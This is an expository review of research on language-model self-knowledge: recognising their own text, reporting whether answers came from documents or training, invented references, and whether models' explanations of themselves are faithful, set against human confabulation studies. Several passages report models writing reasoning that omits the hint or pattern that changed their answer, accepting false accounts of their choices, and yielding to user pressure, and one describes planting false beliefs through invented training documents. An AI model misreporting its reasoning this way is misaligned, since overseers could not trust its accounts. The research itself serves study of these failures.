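Part of the explanation is surprise, which is −ln p for a token that the model had given probability p. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has about 4.6. Text that a model wrote itself consists mostly of tokens it considers likely, so it contains few surprises. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and found that the entropy H changed roughly as

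ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

where S is the surprise of the added token, H is the entropy before it and ΔH is the change. On average, a token that the model samples itself has a surprise equal to H, so the first term is zero and only β remains. In ordinary web text, β was near zero. At the start of a reply in a chat, it was strongly negative, so even a token that was no more surprising than expected made the next prediction more certain.

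Steering Llama 3.1 70B along directions that represented low surprise reduced the entropy of its predictions, and steering towards high surprise raised it. The model therefore uses information about how surprising a text is. But low surprise doesn't show that the model wrote a passage, because someone else's text would also contain few surprises if the model had memorised it. Low surprise resembles familiarity, which misled Jacoby's distracted students about names they had recently read.

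Some evidence suggests that more than predictability is involved. The directions that represented surprise and entropy when the post-trained model read its own turns were almost at right angles to those that represented them when it read another model's turns in the same chat format. But the other model was Qwen 2.5 3B, which is far smaller, so the two sets of turns probably differed in quality as well as authorship. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that activations can also be used to distinguish a model's own news summaries from human ones, but a signal for machine-written text in general would be enough for that.

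### An inserted word

Someone who wonders whether they meant to say a word can try to remember what they were thinking beforehand. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models do something comparable. The model read a short sentence and had to answer immediately with a word the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

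Claude usually said it had not meant to say "bread". Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a direction for "bread" to the model's activations on the tokens of the sentence before the reply. To find this direction, Lindsey had recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for many other words. With the direction added, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intentional. In one example, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it as too strange.

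The text of the conversation was the same in both cases. If the model had decided only by rereading the words and working out what it would have said, adding the direction should have made no difference. Its answer must therefore have depended partly on activations from before the reply. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the reply against an earlier intention, meaning its prediction of what it would say.

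Two controls support that interpretation. First, adding a direction for a random other word did not have the same effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbance alone. This matters because Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent introspection in models is only a reaction to anything unusual. Second, the "bread" direction had to be present before the reply. Adding it later, during the question about intention, did not make the model accept the word.

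The added direction may have changed the sentence's meaning for the model rather than the model's intention. If the sentence seemed related to bread, "bread" would be a sensible answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, which shows that the words remained available but not that their meaning was unaffected.

On either interpretation, this result is the closest match so far to the source monitoring framework, in which traces of mental work help people judge whether they produced something themselves. When Lindsey planted such a trace, the model described a word it had not chosen as its own. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The study used only one wording of the question.

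### Reporting that a reply was prefilled

Developers and users can sometimes write the beginning of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B that this might have happened and asked it to check after answering. One request was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". When they prefilled "Haggis is", the model usually reported that somebody else had begun its reply.

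The researchers then altered what the model could retrieve about the request. As a model writes, its attention heads read stored results from processing earlier tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for the request with those from "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". After that, the model almost never reported the prefill. Making the same replacement after the model had freely chosen a food could cause it to report a prefill that had never happened.

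The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it needs to report, not while it writes. The researchers also split the effect of the replacement into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. The first part left the report unchanged, while the remainder changed it as much as the whole replacement did. The explicit report therefore uses a different mechanism from the automatic drop in entropy.

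The stored results that Asvin G. and Lindsey describe as holding the model's intention also represent the request itself. After the replacement, an answer about haggis fits a request for haggis, and an answer about pizza doesn't, so the model could be checking the answer against the question. That check can't explain the original detection, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". The model must have used something else, perhaps an earlier choice of food or just the abrupt opening.

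The separation between the two mechanisms helps explain why direct questions can give such poor results. A model may respond differently to its own text at every token and still say it didn't write it, because that response and its answer about authorship depend on different information. Similarly, unfamiliar names left clear signals in the activations of models that never declined to answer.

Most of these models are small or well behind the current best, and the tasks are far simpler than those in ordinary use. Agents are a harder test, because their context mixes their own words with search results, files and messages from other programs.

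None of these experiments involved an invented fact. A researcher could let a model fabricate a reference early in a long conversation and later ask it whether the user had supplied the reference. Crediting the user would be a source error much like those in the word-pair task. A model that correctly said it had written the reference could still be wrong about whether the reference came from anything it had learned.

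## Can a model tell whether an answer came from a document or from its training?

When a user supplies a document and asks a question, the model may answer from the document or from what it learned in training, and the wording may be the same either way. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated how models produce a reply when someone later asks which source they used. They altered what a model had stored while answering, then asked it about the source.

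### The key-value cache

As a model processes a token, each attention head computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The software keeps them in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. Each later token produces a list of its own, a query q. The head compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values:

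output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, with each aᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√n)

where n is the length of a key. A token's key therefore affects how much weight it gets, and its value is the information it passes on.

The key and value a model stores for a token depend on the text before it. The word "France" in a question has different cached keys and values after a document about Paris than after a sentence about snow. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced these stored keys and values in their experiment with haggis.

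Afendulev and colleagues started from 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the painters of famous works. They tested two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question, and told it to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. After the model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected results were as follows.

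| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

The experiments used only eligible dialogues, meaning those in which the model gave the expected answer and source report before any intervention.

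### Rereading, judging or remembering

A model could produce these reports by rereading the document and checking whether it contains the answer. It could also compare the answer with what it learned in training and infer that "Tokyo" must have come from the document because that answer is wrong. Or it could read a trace left in the cache while it was answering.

To test the rereading explanation, the researchers let a model read that the capital was Tokyo and answer "Tokyo". They then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Ottawa, leaving the stored question and answer unchanged. The model still reported that its answer came from the document. In the reverse test, the model answered "Paris" from memory, and the researchers then inserted a document that named Paris as the capital. The model still reported answering from memory. These edits changed none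 of the reports in any of the four models, although the models could quote a replacement document when asked.

Judging the answer against knowledge can't be the whole explanation either, since the table shows the same answer, "Paris", with two different reports of its source. To test this more directly, the researchers paired dialogues that had the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the keys and values for the question and answer from one dialogue into the other, which kept its own document. For example, a model that had read about melting snow and answered "Paris" would normally credit its own knowledge. When the copied keys and values came from a dialogue whose document named Paris, it credited the document instead.

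The models' reports followed the transplanted cache in every eligible case, in all four models and in both directions. Transplants between dialogues with the same kind of document changed nothing. When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

The visible words were identical before and after, so the source report must depend on a trace of the earlier processing. A model that relies on such a trace won't necessarily check the text, which may help explain why the models tested by Ranjan and colleagues misjudged who had supplied a word even though the conversation contained the answer.

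The researchers then looked for the part of the cache that carries the trace. For the two smaller models, they calculated d, the average difference between the values stored after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. They steered the models by replacing each stored value v with v + αd or v − αd. With an irrelevant document, this changed 43% of reports in OLMo and 5% in Qwen at α = 1, and all of them at α = 2. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The averaged directions also worked for kinds of fact that the researchers had not used to find them.

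Another test used directions in the keys as well as the values. When the researchers transplanted the whole question-and-answer cache but restored the recipient's original component along these directions, only 1.1% of reports changed in OLMo and none in Qwen. When they transplanted only the components along these directions, 97.9% changed in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from a small part of the cache.

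### Using a document or merely having one

The experiments don't show whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained an answer. When the document named Tokyo as the capital of France, the model must have used it, because it would otherwise have answered "Paris". But when the document names Paris, the model could have given the same answer from its training. It still attributes the answer to the document, and the answer alone doesn't show whether that attribution is correct.

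Some of the results fit the idea that the trace records which sources were available rather than which one the model used. In three of the four models, transplanting only the stored question changed at least 75% of reports, while transplanting only the stored answer changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore existed before the model began its answer, although the model might already have settled on a source by then.

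Other results suggest that the same value directions are connected to which source the model uses. When the researchers steered along them while the model was answering, they could change the source it drew on. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's false value to the true one, despite the instruction to follow the document. Steering towards the document, against an instruction to distrust it, switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions rarely switched answers, except in the second case, where they switched 24% of OLMo's. Even so, a signal that relevant evidence is available could affect both the choice of source and the later report. Afendulev and colleagues leave the question open.

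The results also don't show how accurate source reports are in general, because the researchers selected dialogues in which the report matched their expectation and used only one wording of the source question. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of dialogues passed this filter, which is encouraging for such simple facts. But the researchers based their expectation on the type of document, not on an independent measurement of what the model had used.

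The source question also allowed only two answers, the document or the model's own knowledge. If a model had invented a birthday, "own knowledge" would be the nearest option, but it would wrongly imply that the model had some record of the date. A trace that separates documents from everything else would not help distinguish a retained fact from a guess.

### Reading the source from activations

A reliable way to identify an answer's source would be useful even if models could not report it themselves. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held liable after its chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that did not exist. If the airline had known that the answer did not come from its policy documents, it could have checked the answer.

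Researchers built a set of examples in which a model had only one source for each answer. They tested whether the model could supply a name from a Wikipedia passage, such as the author of *Frankenstein*, without seeing it. They removed the names it could supply, so that it had to complete those sentences from memory, and left in the others, so that it had to read them. They then used probes to classify the source from the model's activations.

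The researchers scored the probes with macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and has a maximum of 1. The better probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 at the first token of the answer, and up to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording of the passages provided some, but not most, of the information about where the answer came from.

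These examples differ in more than their source, since the names to be recalled were familiar and absent from the passage, while the names to be read were unfamiliar and present. A probe could therefore have learned to detect a familiar name or a visible answer. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers paired known facts with irrelevant paragraphs. The probe still attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it was not just detecting the presence of a paragraph. But when the paragraph contained the right answer in an unrelated context, the probe's accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 72.4%, compared with 97.7% on ordinary passages. The accuracy of a more complex probe fell to 54.1%, close to guessing.

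When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models prefer the context when either source could supply the answer. This is plausible, but it assumes that the probe is accurate in these cases, where they have no independent way to check it.

They also found that answers the probe traced to the wrong source were more often false. Relying on misleading context when the model needed its memory increased errors by up to about 70%, and relying on memory when it needed the passage increased them by about 30%. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, the error rates would be about 34% and 26%. The link need not be causal, since a confusing question could lead a model to both the wrong source and the wrong answer. Many answers from the right source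 were also false.

### When the document repeats what the model knows

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) explains that if a model's memory and a retrieved document would produce identical text, the output can't show which one the model used. This overlap is common because search tools often retrieve documents from the same sources as the training data.

One alternative is to remove parts of the context and see whether the answer becomes less likely. For a passage c, a simple score is

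score(c) = ln p(answer | full context) − ln p(answer | context without c)

Suppose removing a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.1. The score is about 2.2, and the passage clearly mattered. If the model also learned the fact in training, the probability might fall only to 0.85, for a score of about 0.06. An irrelevant passage would score about the same. So a low score can mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model didn't need it.

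Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods that rely on removing text. They trained models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and withheld a second collection. Each of 1,987 questions came with three passages from each collection, in random order. They adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned by the model or available to it only from the context. The best score was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

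This result is compatible with the success of the probes. Trinh and colleagues did not test probes like those of Brink and colleagues or ask models to report their sources. The methods they did test weren't designed for the purpose, so they had to add a labelling rule. Their labels also recorded whether a passage had been in the training data, not whether the model used it for a particular answer. But the result is a good reason not to treat a low score as evidence that a model answered from memory.

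### Facts without a source

A user may also want to know which training document an answer came from. Training documents only change the model's weights, which change again with every new document, whereas a conversation leaves traces in the cache. Ordinary pretraining doesn't specifically reward linking a fact to the document it came from. Many facts occur in thousands of documents, so an answer may have no single source.

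The closest human condition is source amnesia, or forgetting where one learned a fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide indirect evidence of something similar in a model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and on as many ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

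The researchers then warned the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. The warning reduced belief in the false claims only slightly, although a model that could trace its belief about cakes to those documents should have been able to discard it. For most of the false claims, the model's activations also resembled its activations for true statements.

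The exceptions were claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it, probably by judging the claim's content. The experiment does not rule out that the model kept some trace of where its claims came from, since nobody asked it where it had learned about cakes, but any such trace did little to stop the model from accepting false claims.

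### Invented references

Requests for references show the problem, but they cover two different tasks. A user who writes "List ten papers on climate change" is asking for facts about the literature, while a user who writes "Where did you get that?" is asking the model to report its source. A model can invent a paper in reply to either request, but only in the second case would the invention be a source error.

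Most measurements concern the first task. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked 8,913 of them. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with known sizes, the scores roughly followed

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. These two variables explain about 60% of the variation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 and 0.43 on these topics.

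The types of errors varied with model size. Llama 3.2 1B mostly filled in a template. Eight of its nine references on political science were to one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. Medium-sized models more often named real papers but got some of the details wrong. Llama 3.1 405B got 72% of references fully correct, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

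One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four tested it against human judgements without using his ratings. In that test, the service never classified an invented reference as real, though it failed to identify some real ones.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also separates invented papers from real ones cited with corrupted details. It notes that 66 of the 100 false citations found in NeurIPS 2025 papers were complete inventions. A complete invention is weaker evidence of a partial memory than a real paper cited with corrupted details.

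The author names in invented references also suggest that frequency has an influence. Zhao and colleagues found that these names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. When a name did match, that researcher had published 68.8% more papers on average than authors listed in comparable real references. A prominent name appears often in training data, so a model can easily produce it without recalling a paper by that person.

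Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models and classified between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references as fabricated, depending on the model. The rate rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5, but fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. These figures are probably a little high, because eight of 75 references classified as fabricated turned out to be real when checked.

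All ten models fabricated more when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work, as one would expect if they recall frequently cited papers best. The size of the difference is uncertain because Naser's overall rates, 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for seminal work, are hard to reconcile with a highest rate of 56.8% for any single model.

When the models were asked about the same topics without a request for references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts cause this kind of fabrication. That is true in the narrow sense that the models gave no references unless asked, but the questions didn't require any either. The request creates the opportunity for the error but doesn't explain why a model cites a paper that does not exist.

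### Training models to remember their sources

Developers can try to supply the missing link between a fact and its source during training. In 2024 Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues introduced source-aware training, in which each document carries an identifier that the model learns to give as a citation. They tested it on artificial biographies, where each citation supported a single fact.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. They first added each document's title to the end of its text. The models could often cite a passage they had memorised word for word, but they rarely learned to link a paraphrased fact to its document's title.

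The researchers therefore generated extra training examples that linked titles and contents in both directions. Some gave a title and asked about the document's contents, and others gave a fact and asked for the title. This improved citation precision on every task for two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by up to 30.2 percentage points. Performance was still improving when the extra material reached 16 times the length of the original documents.

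Part of this reliability came from the software, which allowed the model to cite only titles from the collection, so it could choose the wrong document but not invent one. For Wikipedia and the web, a correct citation shows only that the document supports the answer, because the model may have first learned the fact elsewhere. The fictional documents are better evidence of where the model learned a fact, because their contents could not have been in its earlier training.

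GPT-4.1 answered the questions considerably better than the Qwen models but cited sources less reliably than the models with the extra training, so better recall of facts evidently does not ensure reliable citation. *OLMoTrace* (2025) instead searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's output, without relying on the model's memory. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that particular document.

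### Labels and clues

According to the source monitoring framework, human memories usually carry no label identifying their source. The trace in the model's cache looks more like such a label, because a few directions control the model's report almost completely and the model doesn't check the document again. But if the trace records only that a relevant document was available, the report is still an inference, and it will be wrong when the model had a document but answered from memory. None of the experiments has fully separated whether the model used a document from whether one was available, so it isn't yet clear which the trace records.

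The titles that Huang and colleagues added are closer to real labels, but the models needed training to use them. A model without that training has even less evidence of where it learned something than a person does. It has no memory of sights or sounds from reading a document, so it has to rely mainly on the content of the claim. A medical claim, for example, suggests a medical journal as the source and a prominent researcher in the field as the author.

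Source amnesia is a fair description of what the model lacks, but it doesn't explain why the model invents references. Most people can't remember where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, but they don't usually invent a book when asked for their source.

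## When can a model's explanation of itself be believed?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people explain their behaviour, they often work out what could plausibly have caused it and sincerely report that as the actual cause. They borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name answers at once but, if asked how they came up with it, can only say that it just came to them. People are much more fluent about why they took a job or like a friend, but Nisbett and Wilson argued that these explanations often have no better basis.

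Confabulation can be about reasons instead of events, and healthy people confabulate in this way. Language models explain their answers just as fluently, but an explanation might describe what the model computed or only what people usually say about such answers.

### Plausible reasons

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

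In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the frequency of the intended answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it or they liked the box.

The ordinary reasons some of those students gave may have been true. If 10% would have named the intended brand without seeing the word pair, they make up about half of those who named it. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

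A study by Nisbett and Bellows deals with some of these problems. Participants read a long job application in which the researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application predicted the effects from a brief description of each detail. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

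| Rating | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants correctly identified what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers predicted those effects equally well (0.98). For the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what influences people. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

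This rule is harder to apply than it looks. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote the psychologist White's objection that accurate reports and introspective access need not go together. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a guest who says they enjoyed a party because of the people may have checked only that their worst enemies weren't there. That check gives the guest an advantage over observers but doesn't reveal how the enjoyment arose.

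People can also be much more accurate than these studies suggest. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weight people said they gave each feature of their options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Perhaps people know more about features they deliberately compare than about influences they never consider, such as where an item lies on a table.

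### Explaining choices one did not make

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) describes an experiment that he and Joseph LeDoux carried out with one such patient. They showed a snowstorm to the right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left, then asked the patient to point to related pictures. The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel, and the right hand pointed to a chicken.

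Only the patient's left hemisphere could produce speech, and it had no information about the snow. When the researchers asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for reasons.

This case is unusually clear because the researchers themselves supplied the real cause of the choice. But split-brain patients are few, and their hemispheres may not be as separate as the classic account implies. *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that these patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view and report them in words.

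*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that used a conjuring trick on healthy people. Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three pairs, the photograph showed the face the participant had rejected.

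Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% even when interviews afterwards were counted. The researchers called this choice blindness. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the face they were handed had, which can't have been their reason for choosing the other. Others described the face they had chosen. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

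In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues used computer analysis to compare the wording of 80 more people's explanations for real and swapped choices, and again found very few differences. This could mean that people invent reasons for their real choices too. It could also mean that they describe what they like about the face in front of them, which would give a true reason only when they had chosen that face.

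Participants may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at the unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised.

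Ten participants never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. This shows that people will sometimes give reasons they know to be false simply because a researcher has asked for them. However, the swaps were easier to notice than in the 2005 experiment with faces on cards, because there was no sleight of hand and participants had five seconds to study each picture before explaining their choice. The result therefore doesn't show that the 2005 participants had noticed most of the swaps.

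### Telling a model that it chose differently

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in people and ran a related test on 15 language models. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then had to justify their choice. Sometimes the screen then showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

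The models also compared two answers and gave reasons. Wu left the text unchanged but calmly told each model in the next message that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive, but when told that it had preferred that answer, it praised the answer for directly addressing the request.

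The models had an easier task than the people, because their original choice was still in the context. Wu made the task harder by having them give only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The other six still almost always objected. Wu concludes that some models detect the false account by matching it against their earlier text instead of monitoring themselves.

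That conclusion is reasonable, but even when the models had written only a letter, they could check it against the choice later attributed to them. A model that writes "B" and then accepts that it preferred A is failing to use text in its context, like the models in the word-pair test that mislabelled their own words. The experiment can't show whether the model also kept some internal record of its choice.

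Wu also tried open pressure. The prompt described the model's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This suggests that the preferences a model states can depend heavily on what the user seems to want, although changing an opinion on request is not a false report about the past.

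### Explanations that omit the cause

In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of the model's features estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. An observer who knew nothing about the model would probably have guessed the same method, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict.

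Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these written steps become part of the context and can influence the answer, but they can still leave out other influences. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Like the shoppers, they were influenced by position but gave other reasons.

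Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a hint changed the model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning may have been accurate but incomplete, and a reader could not have learned from it what had changed the answer.

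*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that once a model has been given a user's opinion, it can't faithfully simulate the decision it would have made without that opinion. Asking the model for that decision is therefore unreliable. The researchers instead let models send the question to another copy of themselves with the biasing information removed, and the copy's answer shows what the model would have decided. People have no equivalent way to find out what they would have chosen.

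### Detecting an injected concept

Some of what models report about themselves depends on their internal states. In Lindsey's inserted-word experiment, altering Claude's earlier activations changed whether it accepted a word as its own. Lindsey also told Claude that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked it directly whether it noticed one and what it was about.

In one trial, Lindsey took a direction derived from text in capital letters and added it to Claude Opus 4.1's activations. The model immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey cautions that the model's further remarks, such as calling the thought overly intense, may be embellishments.

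The immediate reply matters because the model had not yet written anything that could reveal the injection. Gazzaniga describes how outward behaviour can mislead researchers. He and a colleague showed the word "bow" to one hemisphere of a patient's brain and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word on the same sheet of paper, which made it look as if the brain had combined the words. A model could similarly infer that something is wrong from its own repeated writing about shouting.

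In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. The percentages for detection and naming exclude incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept correctly, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
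| False alarms with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The absence of false alarms in 30 trials is weak reassurance, because a true rate of almost 10% could still produce none. More importantly, injections made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to other unusual questions. At one layer and injection strength, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their case on the layers where Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it gave any of these false answers.

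Even there, the models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying it. Their wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words with no connection to the injected concept. In one variation, Lederman and Mahowald made the model output the concept word, such as "Bread", before asking the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected injections almost as often as before, but its replies included the right concept much less often, especially when the injection had been in later layers.

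Correct names also appeared later in the reply than wrong ones, after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the injected direction gradually pushes the model towards the right word, much as steering makes a model talk about any topic. The same explanation could apply to Claude's remark about shouting, although Claude was not among the models they tested.

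They compare this result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people because the signal that something is unusual is genuine but the description of what it is is invented. A model might similarly be right that one of its answers has a problem but make up what the problem is.

A model's denial is also weak evidence that nothing happened. When the models replied that they had noticed no injection, their middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection, but later layers reversed this. As with unfamiliar names, the activations contained information that the reply did not reflect.

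### A test for trusting a self-report

Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection. Many philosophers require privileged access, meaning that people know their own mental states in a way that nobody else can. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a lighter definition that puts less weight on this requirement. Lindsey requires that a report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, that this dependence not rely on the model's own output, and that the report come from an internal representation of the state. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on the last condition.

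For deciding how much to trust a report, Lindsey's causal requirement can be combined with Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. A report deserves weight as evidence about a model's internal state if it meets three conditions:

- It depends causally on that state.
- It changes to match when the state changes, and stays the same when only something irrelevant does.
- It is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has read the same text.

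A causal link between a model's internal state and its explanation is not enough to make the explanation believable. Qwen's claim to have hands depended on its activations but did not describe them. Accuracy is not enough either, because a model might correctly call itself a language model as a result of its training, regardless of its current state.

Suppose a model's stated confidence correctly predicts whether its answers are right in 75 of 100 cases. If a second model, given only the questions and answers, also predicts 75 correctly, the result is not evidence that the first has special access to its own state, though its confidence statements may still be useful. If the second model predicts only 65 correctly, the first probably used information that was not in the text.

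Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. But a model might predict what it will do by working through the task, without any information about how it does the task. The observer test therefore works best together with experiments that change the model's internal state. Researchers can make such changes much more precisely in models than in people.

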